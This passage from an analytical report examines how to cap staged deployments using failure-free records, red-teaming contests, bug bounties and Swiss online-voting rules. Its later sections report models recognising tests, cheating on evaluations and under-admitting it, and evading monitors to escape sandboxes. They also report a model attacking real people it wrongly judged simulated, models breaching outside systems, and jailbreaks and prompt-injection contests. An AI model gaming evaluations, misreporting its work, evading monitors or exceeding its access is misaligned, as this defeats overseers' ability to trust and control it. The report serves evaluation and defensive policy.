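P can instead stand for the probability that failures are merely very rare. In another of their examples, an assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence of no accident during road tests. This gives k = 3, so the developer can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After three months without an accident, it has 13 vehicle-months of experience, enough for the nine cars to continue for another 4.3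 months.

This approximation works only while the permitted rate adds little risk. At 10,000 kilometres a month per car, it adds about 1 percentage point over 100 vehicle-months. A system with many users reaches the limit quickly. If the assessor believes that the failure probability is at most one in a million, that rate adds about 1 percentage point of risk in a stage of 10,000 uses, but nearly 10 points in a stage of 100,000. More failure-free use does not reduce this added risk, because the calculation still uses the permitted rate. An assessor who began with a permitted rate of 1 in 1,000 would still assume that rate after a billion failure-free uses. The developer has to justify a lower rate by other means, such as simulation or further verification.

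### What happens after a failure

A single failure proves that the system has a fault, so P drops to zero and all the confidence disappears. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, because an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is a strong warning if the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million. Strigini and Povyakalo add that operators of critical systems already take a system out of service after a failure until they have found and fixed the fault, or shown that it is tolerable.

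The approach works less well later, because a large fleet will have accidents even if it is acceptably safe. A system that fails on average once in 100 million uses has about a 10% chance of failing in its first 10 million. Bishop and colleagues say their method cannot yet distinguish such bad luck from a system that is ten times worse than it should be.

Zhao and colleagues offer a version that tolerates rare failures. The assessor states how confident they are that the failure rate meets an engineering goal, and also sets a lowest possible failure rate for any real vehicle, since tyres and engines sometimes fail too. The method then combines these beliefs with the number of failures observed, again assuming the worst about anything the assessor hasn't specified. It produces a probability that the failure rate is below a target, rather than the probability that the next stage will be free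 of failures.

The level of detail in the records matters here. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers software that monitors a driverless car and decides whether to intervene. The software can err by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. The paper compares an assessor who knows which kind of error occurred with one who knows only that there was an error.

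As long as there are no failures, both assessors need the same number of correct decisions to reach 95% confidence. After one failure, they need very different numbers. In one scenario, the software makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first error. The assessor who knows the type of error then needs about 10 trillion more to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the assessor who doesn't know it. Under weaker prior assumptions, the better-informed assessor can never regain that confidence.

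This happens because a good system might almost never make one of the two kinds of error. An error of that kind is therefore strong evidence that the system is not good, and an assessor whose records don't distinguish the two kinds misses that evidence. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who doesn't know the types calculate the result for every possible combination and use the lowest. Their scenarios use illustrative numbers, but for a staged deployment it seems wise to decide what to record about failures before the first one happens.

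### Are the uses independent?

The formulas treat each use as a separate trial with the same chance of failure. Bishop and colleagues think this is a tolerable approximation if failures are rare, but it can be very inaccurate. If voting software has a fault that depends on the ballot's layout, the fault may affect every vote in one election and none in the next. A million votes in a single election would then be closer to one trial than to a million.

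Salako and Muhammad test what happens if the assessor is not quite sure that the trials are independent. Failure-free use increases confidence at first, as usual, but eventually more of it reduces confidence, which falls to zero in the long run. This is because failures may come in clusters. A bad system with clustered failures can go for very long periods without one, so an extremely long failure-free run may fit it better than a good system whose rare failures are scattered. This is a worst case, and if the doubt about independence is small, it matters only after a very long run. Still, it suggests counting elections, seasons or cities as well as individual uses.

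### Has the system or its setting changed?

An update may change a system's probability of failure, so a failure-free record from the previous version is relevant only if the new version is no worse. This is a serious problem for systems built on machine learning, because developers often retrain or replace them. Salako and Muhammad say that their results hold only between significant updates. If a system had 10,000 uses a month and its operator restarted the count after each monthly update, the record would never exceed 10,000 uses.

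Bishop and colleagues would let the assessor count the old version's record in full toward the new version if there is convincing evidence that the update did not reduce safety. In practice, nobody can be certain of that. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, therefore look for a way to count part of the old evidence.

In one hypothetical example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse situations make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer. An assessor starts out 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter, and 80% confident for each season that it fails at most once in 10,000 situations. The assessor wants to show that the car fails less than once in 1,000 summer situations. With 200 failure-free summer situations and no winter record, the assessor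 can be 84.4% confident of this. Adding a record of 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises that confidence to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer situations would. Beyond that, more winter driving adds very little, because the assessor remains unsure whether winter results carry over to summer.

The earlier driving counts for much less than full credit, at a ratio of about eight to one, even though the car was moving to an easier environment. Staged deployments usually move from easy conditions to hard ones, in which case the assumption that the new setting is no worse would be false. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the car's software fixed and leave updates for future work.

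### Do early users resemble later ones?

The first users of a system are often volunteers, or people the operator chose because they were easy to serve. Suppose 1 in 20 members of the public uses a screen reader, the system fails for these people once in 500 uses, and none of them took part in the first stage. The first 10,000 uses could then pass without a failure. A stage of 100,000 uses by the general public would include 5,000 by people with screen readers, and about 10 of those would fail.

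The remedy is to choose early users at random from the population the system will eventually serve, or to count failure-free use separately for each important group. A stage may be too small for this. Bishop and colleagues point out that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where the future fleet will drive, and that summer driving provides little evidence about winter driving.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for almost 30 years, expects each tenfold growth of a fleet to turn a new set of quirks into real problems. He writes in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that a fleet of 10 cars can mostly ignore rare situations, but a fleet of 1,000 will often meet ones that its training did not cover, such as the grass fire that stranded a Waymo taxi in the San Francisco Bay Area. The formula for the next stage already allows for some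 of these problems, because it assumes that more use will expose rarer faults, but it does not allow for those that only a large fleet can cause, such as a group of taxis that all stop in the same street.

### Does anyone notice the failures?

A use counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If people notice and report one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate after n uses with no reported failures is 30/n instead of 3/n. After 10,000 such uses, a stage of 100,000 uses could contain 300 failures, most of them also unnoticed. For online voting, the share of failures reported depends largely on whether voters can check their votes and how many do. An operator can estimate this share by deliberately causing harmless failures and counting how many are reported.

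An attacker who ignores a small trial and waits for a larger stage is a harder problem. If the only person who knows of a system's weakness does this, the faulty system is certain to survive its early use and then fail in the larger stage. The formula becomes P / (P + (1 − P)), which equals P, so a clean record of any length provides no evidence that the next stage is safe. The only way to become more confident is to look for the weakness directly, or to make an attack harder or less rewarding.

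### Koopman's objection

Koopman rejects failure-free mileage as a reason to expand deployment. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), a lecture on the future of testing safety-critical systems, he argues that expanding on this basis exposes other road users to undue risk. He extends the criticism to phased releases of software updates and to arguments that a system is "probably perfect", which include reasoning that starts from P. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will" and that testing without a driver in the car is itself unsafe.

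An operator that puts cars on the road to find out whether they are safe has only P to rely on at the start. If P is low, the public bears the risk of the experiment, and a failure-free first month may just be luck.

Koopman would base expansion on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes what this might involve. Before deployment, the developer analyses, simulates and tests the car as far as practicable and follows established engineering standards. After deployment, it monitors the fleet and investigates every incident, including near misses. It also needs a strong safety culture, so that nobody excuses releasing a poor system by saying a later update will fix it.

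Tests alone would leave too much doubt because they can miss rare events. A developer of a self-driving car might collect 100 million miles of road data, simulate 10 billion miles from that data and then drive 10 million miles to check the results. A given event that happens once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of being absent from the data, and the simulations may then omit it too. There may be many kinds of rare event, and together they could be common enough to make the car unsafe.

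Near misses can provide evidence sooner than accidents do. If there were reliably 100 near misses for each fatal accident, 2.75 million miles without a near miss would support the same conclusion as 275 million without a death. But the ratio for a new kind of driver may be very different from the ratio for human drivers, and nobody can measure it before some accidents have happened.

Koopman and Wagner accept small pilot deployments if there is already good reason to expect the car to be safe enough. Bishop and colleagues also require prior confidence before the first car drives. The two groups disagree about whether a number such as P = 0.9 can represent that confidence, and whether a clean record should then be enough to permit a larger deployment.

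Koopman seems right that failure-free use cannot substitute for a good argument made in advance. In the table, almost all the support for large expansions comes from P. But his own approach gives no rule for how much larger the next stage may be, so two assessors with the same safety case could choose very different caps. The formula could serve as an additional limit, blocking an expansion that is too large for the record even if the safety case looks convincing.

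### How software companies decide

Large software services have an easier problem, because most of their failures are frequent, visible and minor. Apple's App Store, for example, lets developers release an update over seven days on a fixed schedule. Companies can also compare users who have the update with a random group who don't, and use the results to decide how fast to expand the release.

The people running a staged deployment usually want to look at the results every day, but anyone who looks often enough will eventually see an alarming difference by chance. Sequential tests correct for this by setting thresholds that keep the overall error rate fixed, however often anyone looks.

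A classic version, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, compares two hypotheses as the data arrive. Suppose a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable and 1 in 1,000 is not, and the company accepts a 5% chance of wrongly approving an update and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting one. It can approve the update after about 3,300 uses without a failure. One failure adds about 2,600 to the number required, and two failures within the first 1,800 uses lead to rejection. Unlike Bishop and colleagues' method, this test still allows approval after a failure, which makes sense if a failure means a crashed app.

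A company can use a sequential test to decide when to stop, but not how many users to include next. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm for choosing that number. The company first sets a budget for total harm, measured for instance in lost orders, and a small acceptable probability of exceeding it. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much harm the update has done so far and how uncertain that estimate is. It then picks the largest group of users that keeps the risk of exhausting the budget within the limit for that stage.

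As a simplified example, suppose the budget is 1,000 lost orders and the risk limit for the stage is 1%. After 10,000 users have received the update, the company estimates that it loses 0.02 orders per user, with a standard error of 0.01. To be 99% sure of staying within the budget, it has to plan for a loss of about 0.043 orders per user, which limits the update to about 23,000 users in total, or 13,000 more. If the estimated loss had been zero with the same standard error, the next stage could have included about 33,000 more users.

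Li and his co-authors prove that the risk of the release stays within its limit if each stage stays within its share of that limit. With an overall limit of 5% and five stages, each stage gets about 1%. Their algorithm never gives the update to more than half of the users in a stage, because an even split makes the comparison with the old version most precise. If the allowed risk is used up, it gives the update to no one. Like Bishop and colleagues' method, it needs a prior estimate of the risk for the first stage.

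Li and colleagues also simulated a method from clinical trials that adjusts how many people receive each treatment as results come in. The speed of expansion and the amount of harm varied unpredictably with the method's settings. This is unsurprising, because the method is designed to find the better treatment, not to stay within a budget.

Such an algorithm is useful for a high-stakes system if the company can measure the harm quickly and is entitled to accept some of it. A hospital might use it to limit the extra minutes that a new scheduling program adds to waiting times. It would be unsuitable for deaths, because few people would agree to allow a set number of them, or for altered votes, because these may never appear in the data. The algorithm also assumes that one user's result does not depend on who else has the update, which is not true of an election.

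## What can independent and public tests find that limited use cannot?

Ordinary users rarely do the things that would reveal a security flaw. Suppose voting software accepts a forged ballot if someone sends it a particular sequence of messages, and an ordinary voter has a one-in-a-billion chance of sending that sequence by accident. Then 10,000 votes have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the flaw. A specialist who reads the software's code might find it in a week, before anyone has used the flaw to change a vote. The same search can also find a flaw that an attacker already knows about but is waiting to use until the software is deployed more widely.

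Testers miss some everyday faults that limited use is better at revealing. Someone trying to break into a voting system, for example, may not notice that older voters misread the screen. An operator therefore needs evidence from both testing and limited use.

### The chance of missing a flaw

Suppose 3,000 people test a system independently of one another, and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. But if the testing rules exclude the faulty part and nobody looks at it, the flaw will be missed however many people take part.

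The 5% chance of missing the flaw holds only if all 3,000 people test the system. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest in attacking AI systems, run by HackerOne, which manages bug bounties, and Hack The Box, which trains security specialists. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active. If the same share of the 3,000 were active, the chance would rise to 27%.

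Testers may also have the same blind spots. If there is a 30% chance that finding the flaw takes a technique none of them knows, the chance that they all miss it rises from 5% to about a third (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05). Recruiting more people with the same training would barely reduce that chance.

Most complex systems have more than one flaw. If a system has 20 flaws and a test has a 5% chance of missing each one, the test will miss one on average, and there is a 64% chance that it will miss at least one. Finding and fixing many flaws does not prove that the system is safe.

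A clean result is weak evidence if nobody knows how hard people looked for flaws. Suppose an official thinks before testing that there is a 50% chance that the system has one serious flaw, and otherwise it has none. After a clean test by 3,000 people, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5%. But if the organiser kept no records, and the number of testers is equally likely to have been 3,000 or 100, the same result is weaker evidence. The larger group would miss the flaw about 5% of the time and the smaller group 90% of the time, so the average chance of missing it is 48%, and the chance of a flaw falls only to 32%.

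In Bishop and colleagues' method, the size of a justified expansion depends mostly on P, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. The well-documented test raises P from 0.5 to 0.95, which is enough for 95% confidence in a stage ten times as large as all past use. The undocumented test raises P only to 0.68, which is too low to justify a stage even half as large as past use.

### Which rules matter most?

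Testers can easily choose too narrow a scope by accident, which can make a test worthless. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. A model that behaves well in isolation may still cause harm once a company connects it to email accounts and payment software. The paper compares this with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. It attributes the crashes largely to failures in how the aircraft's software, other parts and pilots worked together.

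Access to the code can matter more than the number of testers. If reading the code raises each tester's chance of finding a flaw from 0.1% to 1%, 300 people are as likely to find it as 3,000 who see only the running system. In the Swiss test of 2019, researchers found the most serious flaws by reading the published source code. An AI model has no code that people can read in this way, but its developer can give testers a version without safeguards or let them measure the model's internal activity.

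Testers also need access to the same system the operator plans to expand. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, some outside testers received an older model with similar safeguards. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that one firm, Trajectory Labs, got past an earlier version of those safeguards after five days of work. Nobody could tell from this result alone whether the same attack would have worked on the final product.

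Trajectory Labs would have found nothing if its test had lasted two days. Some testers of AI models told Axios that they had far less time than before (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). An attacker can keep trying for as long as the system is in use.

The reward has to be large enough for specialists to choose this work over other uses of their time. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many topics. A specialist who expects a 5% chance of success from 100 hours of work would earn $12.50 an hour on average. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional findings of flaws in its software, which would be worth $86 an hour at the same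 odds and hours. Rewards also attract people who submit many poor reports, so OpenAI pays more for reports that include a reliable demonstration of the flaw.

If a tester publishes a method of attack before the developer has repaired the flaw, others may use it. But if testers are never allowed to publish, the public has to accept the developer's account of what the testers found. A common compromise in software security is to let testers publish after a fixed period or once a repair is ready, whichever comes first.

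The developer usually knows the most about a system and has the strongest interest in a favorable assessment. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic reviewed an outsider's claim to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. The company concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic may well be right, but its conclusion would be more convincing if someone independent had checked it.

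Finally, the rules should state which findings block an expansion. Requiring no flaws at all is too strict for AI models, since skilled people nearly always find some way around their safeguards. But without a stated threshold, the organiser can decide after seeing the results that no finding is serious enough to block the expansion.

### Open competitions and bounties for AI

Since 2025, AI developers and public institutes have run or sponsored several large tests that outsiders could join. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an open challenge in which participants tried to make AI agents violate their policies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a later contest, sponsored by AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read while doing a task for someone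 else. Both papers report that many attackers succeeded.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025) | almost 2,000 people, about 1.8 million attempts, 22 models | over 62,000 successes |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box contest, 2025 (Bozdemir and colleagues) | 217 active people, 10 days, 11 tasks | about 98% solved the first task and 34% the last |
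| Hidden-instruction contest (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026) | 464 people, 271,588 chats, 13 models | 8,648 successes |
| Fable 5 public bounty, 2026 (SC Media) | about 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |

Participants in the agent challenge broke every model on every type of forbidden behaviour, although only about 3% of attempts succeeded. Successful attacks were also easy to reuse. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that when the organisers ran a selection of them, a single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the share was close to 100% for most models. A test gate that required a low success rate per attempt could therefore approve a system that almost any persistent attacker can break.

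The success rate also depends on what the organisers count. In the hidden-instruction contest, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit the attack for judging only if it looked promising. Attacks succeeded in 3% of chats but 13% of submissions. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models to make the comparison fairer to those that lack it, but customers may use the same models with reasoning switched on.

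The HackerOne and Hack The Box contest suggests a way to measure testers' effort. Its organisers knew that every task had a solution, so the share of people who solved each one shows how capable and persistent they were. In a public test of a real system, the organiser could secretly plant a few harmless flaws of varying difficulty. Finding no real flaws would be much stronger evidence that few exist if testers found 9 out of 10 planted flaws than if they found 2. The share of planted flaws found would still overstate testers' ability to find real ones if the real ones were harder to find.

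### Fable 5 and the limits of a clean bounty

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for everyone and had classifiers, separate AI programs that block requests for help with cyberattacks and certain other things. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and went only to selected organisations. The safety of the general release therefore depended on how hard the classifiers were to bypass.

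Anthropic wanted its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts but did not expect them to be perfect, according to its *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of both models. The company gave testers realistic cyberattack tasks that older, weaker models could usually complete. If a tester failed to get Fable 5 to complete one, the likely reason was therefore the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

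Participants in the public bounty found no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, this is fairly strong evidence against a rate of more than one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of similar effort. After a general release, 100 equally skilled attackers could put in 4,000 hours in a week and, at that rate, find as many as 12. The bounty's 100,000 attempts also averaged only 36 seconds each, so much of the effort may have gone into quick variations.

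A small expert team at AISI learned something in days that the public bounty had not shown in 1,000 hours. Anthropic reports that within a few hours, AISI developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to take several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it through a complete one. AISI warned that the testing window was short and that the time its testers needed did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models.

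In another outside test, an unnamed partner of Anthropic tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and none worked. But Hall (2026) writes in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, which runs its own bounty for flaws in AI models, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN counted 91 that worked on the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 130 on the model before that. Both results could be correct, because a jailbreak that works on one subject may fail on another. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in showing that its collection is valuable.

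Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some already on the market, could do the same. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. A group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

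Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor, while the government treated the report as grounds for immediate action. The tests before release could not settle this disagreement because the two had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to stop a deployment. The new classifier used to repair the bypass also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from 0 for a finding of no practical concern to 4 for a critical one, and depends on four things:

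- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can learn the technique

The rater adds up a jailbreak's four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, the level is 0 whatever the other scores. For example, Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have scored high, but the same behaviour would score 0 today because every security scanner can find the flaw.

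Comparing a model with existing tools makes sense when deciding whether it adds to the danger. But it also means the same bypass is rated less severe as rival companies release more capable models, even if attacks are becoming more common. A government using the scale to decide whether deployment can expand might also want an absolute limit, and it would need to decide who does the scoring.

### Protection for people who report flaws

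People who probe a system without permission may break the law or the provider's terms of service, even if they intend to report what they find. A developer may also close their accounts, which ends the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a safe harbour that would protect testers from legal claims over authorised safety tests and from losing access because of legitimate work.

The protection proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would cover only testers who report flaws responsibly, do not take or misuse sensitive information, and avoid otherwise breaking the law. Developers could provide much of this protection without waiting for legislation by publishing explicit permission to test, setting up channels for reporting many kinds of harm, and promising not to retaliate against people who find flaws.

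However, a company's promise cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or give permission to attack someone else's computers. Tests of AI agents can reach outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test, according to Axios. Rules for testing therefore need to protect bystanders as well as testers.

Developers have adopted parts of these proposals through bounty programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives people a central, legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks through HackerOne. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened another programme for cyber jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. A bounty with clear rules protects participants who keep to its scope, but the proposed safe harbour would also help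 people who find a flaw that no bounty covers.

Reports are useful to more than one developer. Attacks from the 2025 agent challenge also worked on models outside it, so a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's models. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It will also take part in a government clearinghouse for information about software flaws, set up under a June 2026 executive order. Anthropic's draft severity scale would help companies and officials compare reports, though they would still have to decide who may see the details before a fix is ready.

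### What if the model recognises the test?

AI models can distinguish some tests from real use, and may behave differently when they do. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 found that a machine was about to dispense a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the evaluation would be.

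AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as it would in real use. In the worst case, though, a model could behave well only because it believed it was being tested, and so pass a test meant to prevent an unsafe expansion.

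Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases where it does not suspect a test, and never where it does. If it never suspected a test, 1,000 test cases would produce 10 failures on average, and almost certainly at least one. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, only 40 of the 1,000 can reveal the misbehaviour, and there is a 67% chance that none of them will. The tester would need about 7,500 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even that many would not help if the model recognised every case that offered an opportunity for serious harm.

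It is hard to tell how close real models come to this worst case. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema notes that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how far to discount the good results.

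Anthropic tried to answer the question directly for the earlier Mythos 5 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model's behaviour generally changed little. This is encouraging, but Anthropic's methods of detecting test awareness often gave different results, so the suppression may have missed some of it. Outside testers have sometimes been more doubtful. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, saw so much test awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

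Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During a test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

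A serious failure should therefore block the next stage whether or not the model suspected a test. A pass should count for less if the model suspected a test in most cases, and the test report should state the share of cases in which it did. The EU's code of practice is a step in this direction. According to Apollo Research (2026), it requires developers to minimise the risk that models deceive evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming, and to add safety margins for uncertainty in their assessments.

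Models can also appear more capable than they are. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or interfering with the evaluation software. When asked, the models admitted cheating less than half the time. An inflated score causes an unnecessary delay if a gate limits dangerous skills, but it is more dangerous if the gate requires a skill, such as finding errors in safety software.

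### What evidence from real use can add

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed the least awareness of being tested in scenarios based on real programming sessions by Anthropic staff. By one measure, these scenarios were indistinguishable from ordinary work, but by two others they still raised more suspicion in the model. Records of ordinary work also contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that matter most.

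The operator can also monitor what the model does in real use rather than in arranged tests. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found certain unwanted actions, all aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, and no overtly malicious actions. Yet an outside tester saw the same model exploit a flaw in its isolated environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but the tester had found something the model could do that the reassuring estimate from use did not cover.

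Such an estimate covers only what the monitor recognises, and monitors are becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make it possible to catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than expected.

In one experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated isolated environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made in the weakest environment succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The result shows that a lack of alarms during a capped stage could mean the monitor missed something. AISI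 tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the experiment does not show how often the released model would escape.

Operators can stage harmless failures to measure how many a monitor misses, as well as how many users report. They can also keep records so that investigators can search them again after learning of a new kind of failure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a requirement to keep the data from all use of these models for 30 days, partly to help detect attacks spread over many requests. Thirty days would be too short if outsiders took two months to discover the problem.

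Anthropic's strongest argument from real use is that its previous models behaved in deployment broadly as its tests had predicted. This is some reason to trust its tests of a similar new model, but a weaker one when the new model is much better at recognising tests, or when the next stage brings in a different kind of user. The first organisations to receive Mythos models, for example, were mostly defending important software and had little reason to misuse them.

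## How did Switzerland tie the share of online voters to security, and why did it stop in 2019?

Between 2004 and 2019, 15 of Switzerland's 26 cantons let some of their citizens vote online, in more than 300 trials. The government capped the share of voters who could take part, and allowed a canton a higher cap only if its system met stricter security requirements. The trials stopped in mid-2019, a few months after researchers found serious flaws in one of the two systems then in use.

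The cantons, Switzerland's member states, run federal votes, and each decides whether to offer online voting. The Federal Council, the national government, sets the conditions with help from its staff office, the Federal Chancellery. Until 2019, cantons could choose between two systems. The canton of Geneva had built one and shared it with other cantons. Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, offered the other, which used software from the Spanish company Scytl.

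### Three levels of cap

The rules of 2013 set these limits:

| What the system had to offer | Cap within a canton | Cap across Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security | 30% of voters | 10% of voters |
| Individual verifiability | 50% | 30% |
| Complete verifiability | none | none |

Individual verifiability lets voters check that the system registered their votes exactly as they cast them. Complete verifiability adds mathematical evidence that nobody manipulated the registered votes before or during the count.

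SwissCommunity's *Electronic voting* (2014) explained that a canton had to apply to admit more voters, and could do so only once its system met the new requirements. The Federal Chancellery's *Exigences techniques et administratives applicables au vote électronique* (2018) has a separate chapter on the examinations for admitting more than 30% of voters. These covered the cryptographic protocol (the mathematical procedure that protects the votes), the software, the infrastructure, its protection against intruders and the printing of voting papers.

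Federal law also required certification and publication of the source code before a completely verifiable system was first used, and in 2017 the federal government and the cantons agreed to add a public test to these requirements, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*.

It makes sense to demand better evidence as the online share grows. If online voters are evenly split, an attacker who switches every online vote for one side changes the gap between the sides by the full online share. With 10% of votes online, that could reverse a result of 54% to 46%, but not one of 56% to 44%. With 30% online, it could reverse 60% to 40%. With no cap, a successful attacker could produce any result, so the integrity of the vote would depend on whether somebody detected the attack.

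No canton ever met the requirements for exceeding 30%, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2021). The highest share of resident voters ever allowed to vote online in a national vote was just under 2.5%, on 10 February 2019. Swiss citizens abroad did not count towards the caps, and in late 2018 five of the ten cantons with online voting offered it only to them.

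The national cap of 10% therefore never limited online voting, although the 30% cap may have done so in individual cantons. The Swiss trials show how a government can write such a rule and test a system under it, but they provide much less evidence about whether a cap can restrain an operator that is eager to grow.

### What voters and auditors could check

With individual verifiability, each voter receives a sheet by post that lists a secret code for every possible answer. The code for "yes" might be 4821 and the code for "no" 7730. After the voter chooses "yes" on a computer, the screen should show 4821. If it shows anything else, something has gone wrong, and the voter can vote by post or at the polling station instead. A virus on the computer could change the vote to "no", but it should then not be able to get the code for "yes".

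This check covers a vote only until it reaches the electronic ballot box. Universal verifiability is supposed to cover the rest. Auditors use a computer to check mathematical proofs that the votes in the box are the ones counted in the result. Swiss Post compares this to recounting paper ballots.

The server side of the Swiss version had several components that checked one another. The proofs were meant to expose any manipulation, whether by outside attackers or by staff of the company running the vote, even if only one of these components was uncompromised.

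### The plan to remove the cap

On 19 December 2018, before the source code was public, the Federal Council proposed making online voting a regular third way to vote, alongside postal and in-person voting. The Federal Chancellery's explanation of the proposal, *Änderung des Bundesgesetzes über die politischen Rechte* (2018), describes the caps as a temporary way to reduce risk. Under the proposal, the government would no longer need caps because it would admit only completely verifiable systems. An expert group had concluded in April 2018 that such systems could make online voting secure and trustworthy.

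The Federal Chancellery also pointed to more than 300 successful trials, which it said had given the authorities the experience they needed to guarantee security. But by the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1% per trial at 95% confidence. At that rate, if ten cantons each held four votes a year, there would be a failure about once every two and a half years. This also assumes that every failure was noticed, and systems with individual verifiability had been in use only since 2015. Attackers might also have seen little reason to interfere while so few people voted online.

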